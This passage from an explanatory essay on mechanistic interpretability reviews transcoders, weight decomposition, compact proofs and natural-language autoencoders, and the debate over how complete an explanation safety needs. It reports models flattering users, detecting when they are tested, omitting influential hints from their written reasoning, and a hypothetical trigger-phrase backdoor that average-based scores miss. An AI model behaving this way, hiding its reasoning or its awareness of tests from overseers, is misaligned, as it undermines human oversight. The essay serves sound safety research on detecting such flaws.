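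How much of a network counts as explained also depends on how we add up the parts of a graph. Ameisen and colleagues use two scores. The completeness score gives credit for each step that depends mostly on features rather than corrections, while the replacement score counts only the influence that runs through features all the way from the prompt to the answer. For one example prompt, their transcoder scored 0.80 for completeness and 0.61 for replacement. An older type, with a separate transcoder for each layer, scored 0.78 and 0.37. The two graphs explain single steps almost equally well, but in the older type's graph, much more of the influence passes through a correction somewhere between the prompt and the answer.

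### The same answer by a different route

A replacement model, such as a transcoder, can produce the same outputs as the original model through a different mechanism. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) objects that interpretability researchers treat two mechanisms as equally faithful if their outputs always match in tests, even if the readable parts of the transcoder correspond to nothing in the original model. The paper compares the replacement to a model organism, such as a mouse that biologists study to learn about people.

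Ameisen and colleagues recognise the problem and give an example. On a question about Copenhagen, the older type of transcoder showed features for Copenhagen and Denmark reinforcing one another over several layers. The cross-layer transcoder collapsed this into a single step. Its graph is much easier to read, but it is inaccurate if this reinforcement does happen in the original model.

Experiments such as the one with Texas and California are the best answer to the objection, because they change the original model and not just the replacement. But they support only particular arrows in the graph. When Ameisen and colleagues made the same small changes to both models, the effects were fairly similar one layer later, but the differences grew substantially over further layers.

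Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, try to avoid the problem by dividing up the network's own weights instead of training a substitute. They write each table of weights as a sum of simple pieces. For any given input, switching off all but a few of the pieces, fully or partly, should not change the output much.

The pieces must pass this test in any combination. Suppose two pieces are labelled unnecessary, but one adds 5 to a result and the other subtracts 5. Switching off both changes nothing, so a test that removes all the "unnecessary" pieces at once would wrongly confirm the label. The two errors in the ideal gas law partly cancelled in the same way. Bushnaq and colleagues therefore train their method against a program that searches for the most damaging combination.

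They report that their pieces reproduce the network's behaviour with fewer active parts than transcoders need, and can also break down attention, which the transcoders did not cover. This is a clear advance in faithfulness. But their model has four layers and 67 million weights, which is tiny by current standards, and a search for damaging combinations can miss the worst one.

### Proofs that assume the worst

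In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) trained 151 very small networks to pick the largest of four whole numbers from 0 to 63. There are 64⁴ possible inputs, or about 16.8 million, which is just few enough to try them all.

They also worked out how the networks do it. A network gives each number about 3.4 times as much attention as the next lower one, then copies the numbers in proportion to the attention they receive, so it usually outputs the largest. Someone who knows this doesn't have to test every input. For example, if a network gives the right answer for certain inputs that contain at most three different numbers, it must also give the right answer for inputs that mix those numbers. The table gives the average accuracy that each of several proofs guarantees and roughly how many arithmetic operations each proof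 takes.

| Proof | Guaranteed accuracy | Operations |
|---|---|---|
| Tries every input | 99.92% | 141 trillion |
| Uses the network's main structure | 95.31% | 34 million |
| Uses much more of the explanation | 70.2% | 2 million |
| As above, without one trick based on the explanation | 34.9% | 2 million |

Knowing the main structure makes the proof about four million times shorter and weakens the guarantee by less than five percentage points. In the bottom two rows, the proofs are about equally long, but the one that uses more understanding gives a guarantee twice as high. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) recommends using such proofs to assess an explanation's accuracy and simplicity together. An inaccurate explanation gives a weak guarantee, and one as complicated as the network doesn't shorten the proof.

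The test is much stricter than the replacement test because a proof has to allow for the worst possible effect of whatever the explanation leaves out. Gross and colleagues found that small unexplained remainders in several parts of a network, which do little harm in practice, could combine into an enormous error in the worst case. Some of their short proofs could guarantee only an accuracy of almost zero for networks that were right more than 99.9% of the time. The problem will be much worse in a language model than in these one-layer networks, which handle only four numbers, because the remainders are larger and pass through many more layers.

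### Explanations in words

The most striking results of 2026 on large models come from a different method. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, use two copies of a language model. One turns a list of activations into a short text, and the other tries to rebuild the activations from the text alone. The researchers train both to make the rebuilt activations as accurate as possible. They score the result by

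1 − (error of the rebuilt activations) / (error of always guessing the average activations),

so 0 is no better than guessing the average and 1 is perfect. The scores began at 0.3 to 0.4 and reached 0.6 to 0.8.

The texts are easy to read, but they sometimes contain false statements. For example, the text for a passage about a dynasty may name a king whom the passage doesn't mention. The general theme is usually right, and statements that recur in the texts for several neighbouring words are more likely to be true. The training rewards a text for helping to rebuild the activations, whether or not a person would learn anything true from it, so a score of 0.7 doesn't mean that 70% of the statements are correct.

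*Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* also argues, as its title suggests, that a text may correctly identify what information the activations contain without explaining how the network uses it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues did test this in one case. Claude Opus 4.6, a much larger model than Haiku, was about to rhyme "grab it" with "rabbit", and the text for the end of the first line already mentioned a rabbit. They changed "rabbit" to "mouse" and "habit" to "house" in the text, rebuilt the activations from the old and new versions, and added the difference to the model's activations. The rhyme changed in about half the attempts, sometimes with odd results such as "that of a mouse in a house of a cat". The text evidently captured some of what influences the rhyme, but not all of it.

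### Finding a flaw, fixing it and predicting the next one

As with the driver and the mechanic, whether explanations like these are good enough depends on what someone wants to do. Finding the cause of a known flaw requires the least explanation. Early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian or another language. One transcript mentioned vodka, but the model still answered in Russian when the researchers changed this to champagne. The texts suggested that the model was treating these users as non-native speakers of English, which led the researchers to faulty training data in which someone had translated the questions into English but not the answers. The texts could have been wrong in many details without harm, since the researchers could inspect the data themselves.

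OpenAI has used autoencoder features in a similar way to study a model that had learned to give inaccurate health information and then began to behave badly in general. The researchers compared good and bad answers to the same prompts to find the features that contributed most to the difference, then tested those features by strengthening or weakening them. In van Fraassen's terms, they needed to explain one contrast rather than everything the model does.

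To correct a flaw inside the network, an engineer also has to know what else the affected part does. A feature that produces bad medical advice may also help the model describe bad advice in a novel. Bushnaq and colleagues argue that transcoders are poorly suited to this job because their features don't correspond to particular weights, so an engineer can't tell from them which weights to change. Using their own method, they rewrote by hand a small part of their model that helps it predict words about emotions. But an engineer can often get by with an incomplete explanation if she tests for side effects after making the correction.

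Predicting what a model will do with new inputs requires an explanation that stays correct when conditions change. An attribution graph holds the attention patterns fixed at their values for one prompt, so it can't show how they would differ for another. Ameisen and colleagues went beyond single prompts by studying how Haiku adds two numbers below 100, a task with 10,000 possible prompts. Some features track the sum's approximate size, while others activate when, for instance, a number ending in 6 is added to one ending in 9, and indicate that the sum ends in 5. The model combines this information instead of adding column by column. The researchers could make sense of most connections among these features, so their explanation covers a general ability, though only for adding small numbers.

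People can also predict a network's behaviour without looking inside it. Anthropic describes a procedure called CHIVE, in which one AI model looks for unexpected behaviour in another model's answers. It then runs 5 to 15 experiments, each of which changes the prompt and measures how often the behaviour still occurs. If a model stops flattering users when they no longer mention their job, we can use that to predict its behaviour without knowing any of its features. This understanding is shallower than knowing the mechanism, because we don't know when the pattern will break down, but it may be enough for the prompts that users actually write.

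### Why a high average doesn't rule out rare harm

Someone who wants to show that a model will never do something harmful needs much more. Suppose a model is helpful unless a prompt contains a certain phrase, which occurs in one prompt in a million. Our explanation leaves out the mechanism that detects the phrase and is otherwise perfect. Even if substituting it raises the error on those prompts from 2.0 to 10.0, the average error is only 2.000008. The replacement test then gives the explanation

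(10.0 − 2.000008) / (10.0 − 2.0) = 99.9999%.

If the model receives a billion prompts a day, the phrase will come up about a thousand times. Its rarity in ordinary text also gives no protection against someone who knows the phrase and uses it on purpose. The explanation leaves out the one thing we wanted to know, but the omission barely affects the score.

Ordinary testing has the same weakness. To be 95% sure that a model fails on fewer than one in a million random prompts, we would have to try about three million without seeing a failure. We would still learn nothing about prompts that someone has designed to cause a failure.

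Even a proof is useful only if it establishes the property that matters for the purpose. A guaranteed accuracy of 95.31% for the small networks still allows errors on up to 790,000 of the 16.8 million inputs. To rule out a harmful behaviour, a proof would have to cover every input that could cause it, and no such proof exists for large language models. It would also need an exact definition of the harm, which is easy to give for "names the wrong number" but not for "helps someone commit fraud".

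### How full an explanation safety requires

In 2025, Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, set out the most ambitious hopes for the field in *The Urgency of Interpretability*. He described its aim as something like a very precise MRI scan that would fully reveal a model's inner workings. His nearer goal, according to the newsletter Ben's Bites, was to reliably detect most problems in models by 2027. Doctors use MRI scans to find tumours without understanding everything the brain does, and the nearer goal likewise doesn't require a complete explanation of a model. It does require knowing how often the method misses a problem. The case of the Russian answers is encouraging, but one success isn't enough to estimate that rate.

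Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott replied the following month in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (AI Frontiers, 2025) that years of work had failed to provide insight into how AI systems behave. They blame the mistaken assumption that we can understand such complex systems from the bottom up, by working out what the parts do. They could cite Google DeepMind's recent decision to make sparse autoencoders a lower priority. Their argument resembles Putnam's peg argument, in which a complete account of the atoms hid the few facts that mattered.

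The argument works against anyone who hopes that listing millions of features will lead to understanding. But features are already much more general than single weights, and researchers did learn something about how a model answers a question by swapping Texas for California. It is less clear whether the successes of 2026 count against Hendrycks and Hiscott. The texts that led researchers to the faulty training data describe what a model represents, not its mechanism, so a critic of the bottom-up approach can welcome them.

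Neel Nanda, who leads DeepMind's interpretability team, no longer expects to understand models well enough to give robust guarantees. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, 2025) reports that his team has given up trying to reverse-engineer whole networks and now works directly on problems that matter for safety. The team measures progress on "proxy tasks", which stand in for the real problem and have results that researchers can check. It tries the simplest methods first and develops new ones only if those fail. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, a talk from the same week, Nanda cites Anthropic's work on a Claude Sonnet model that could detect when it was being tested. In that work, directly adjusting the activations worked better than more complex methods.

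Proxy tasks are sensible for flaws that researchers can already describe, but less helpful for flaws nobody has thought of, because each task has to target something specific. If a team plants a hidden flaw in a model and then finds it, this shows that its tools work on flaws like the ones people plant. Nanda told 80,000 Hours that he wants a portfolio of methods, each of which adds some confidence that a system is safe. He particularly likes probes, simple programs that detect one kind of information in the activations. If three methods each miss a tenth of dangerous models, and they fail independently, all three will miss only one in a thousand. But if they all rely on the same features, they may all miss the same model.

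Others still defend fuller explanations. Bushnaq and colleagues argue that without a faithful account of the weights, it is hard to edit a model precisely or predict how it will behave on unfamiliar kinds of text. Ayonrinde and Jaburi, in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, argue that networks contain implicit explanations that researchers can extract, and that how well an explanation fits a network is a well-defined question. If they are right, partial explanations are steps towards a full one rather than a collection of useful tricks. But a well-defined question may still take too much work to answer. Neuronpedia, a platform for sharing interpretability research, takes a position closer to Nanda's, that today's tools are imperfect but already good enough for many important questions.

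The two sides disagree mainly about whether a nearly complete explanation can be achieved in time to be useful, and less about what a partial one can do. Present evidence favors Nanda's approach for finding and fixing flaws. A guarantee against rare harm would require the fuller explanations that the other side is working towards, and so far that side has come close to them only in very small networks.

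### What a model writes about its own reasoning

Nanda recommends trying simple methods first, such as reading a model's reasoning. Many language models now write out a chain of steps before they answer, and this text partly explains the answer. It is easy to obtain and follow, but it may leave out something that affected the result.

In 2025 Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic measured how often models' written reasoning includes a hint that influenced their answers. They added hints to some multiple-choice questions, such as a remark that a professor favoured a certain answer. When a hint changed the model's answer, it appeared in Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning only 25% of the time and in DeepSeek R1's 39% of the time.

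The natural language autoencoders provide similar evidence. Their texts suggested that Claude treated 26% of the problems in a programming set as tests, compared with fewer than 1% of real conversations, though it rarely wrote this down. Nobody can check directly whether the texts are right, but Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that these signs became rarer when they rewrote the tests to be more realistic, as we would expect if the texts were detecting something real.

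Written reasoning can still reveal a flaw that occurs often. If an improper influence appears in a model's written reasoning in a quarter of the cases it affects, and the cases are independent, someone who reads the reasoning for ten affected cases has a 1 − 0.75¹⁰ = 94% chance of seeing it at least once. If the influence affects only one case, the reader will probably miss it. If a certain kind of influence never appears in the written reasoning, the cases are not independent, and reading a thousand of them won't reveal it.
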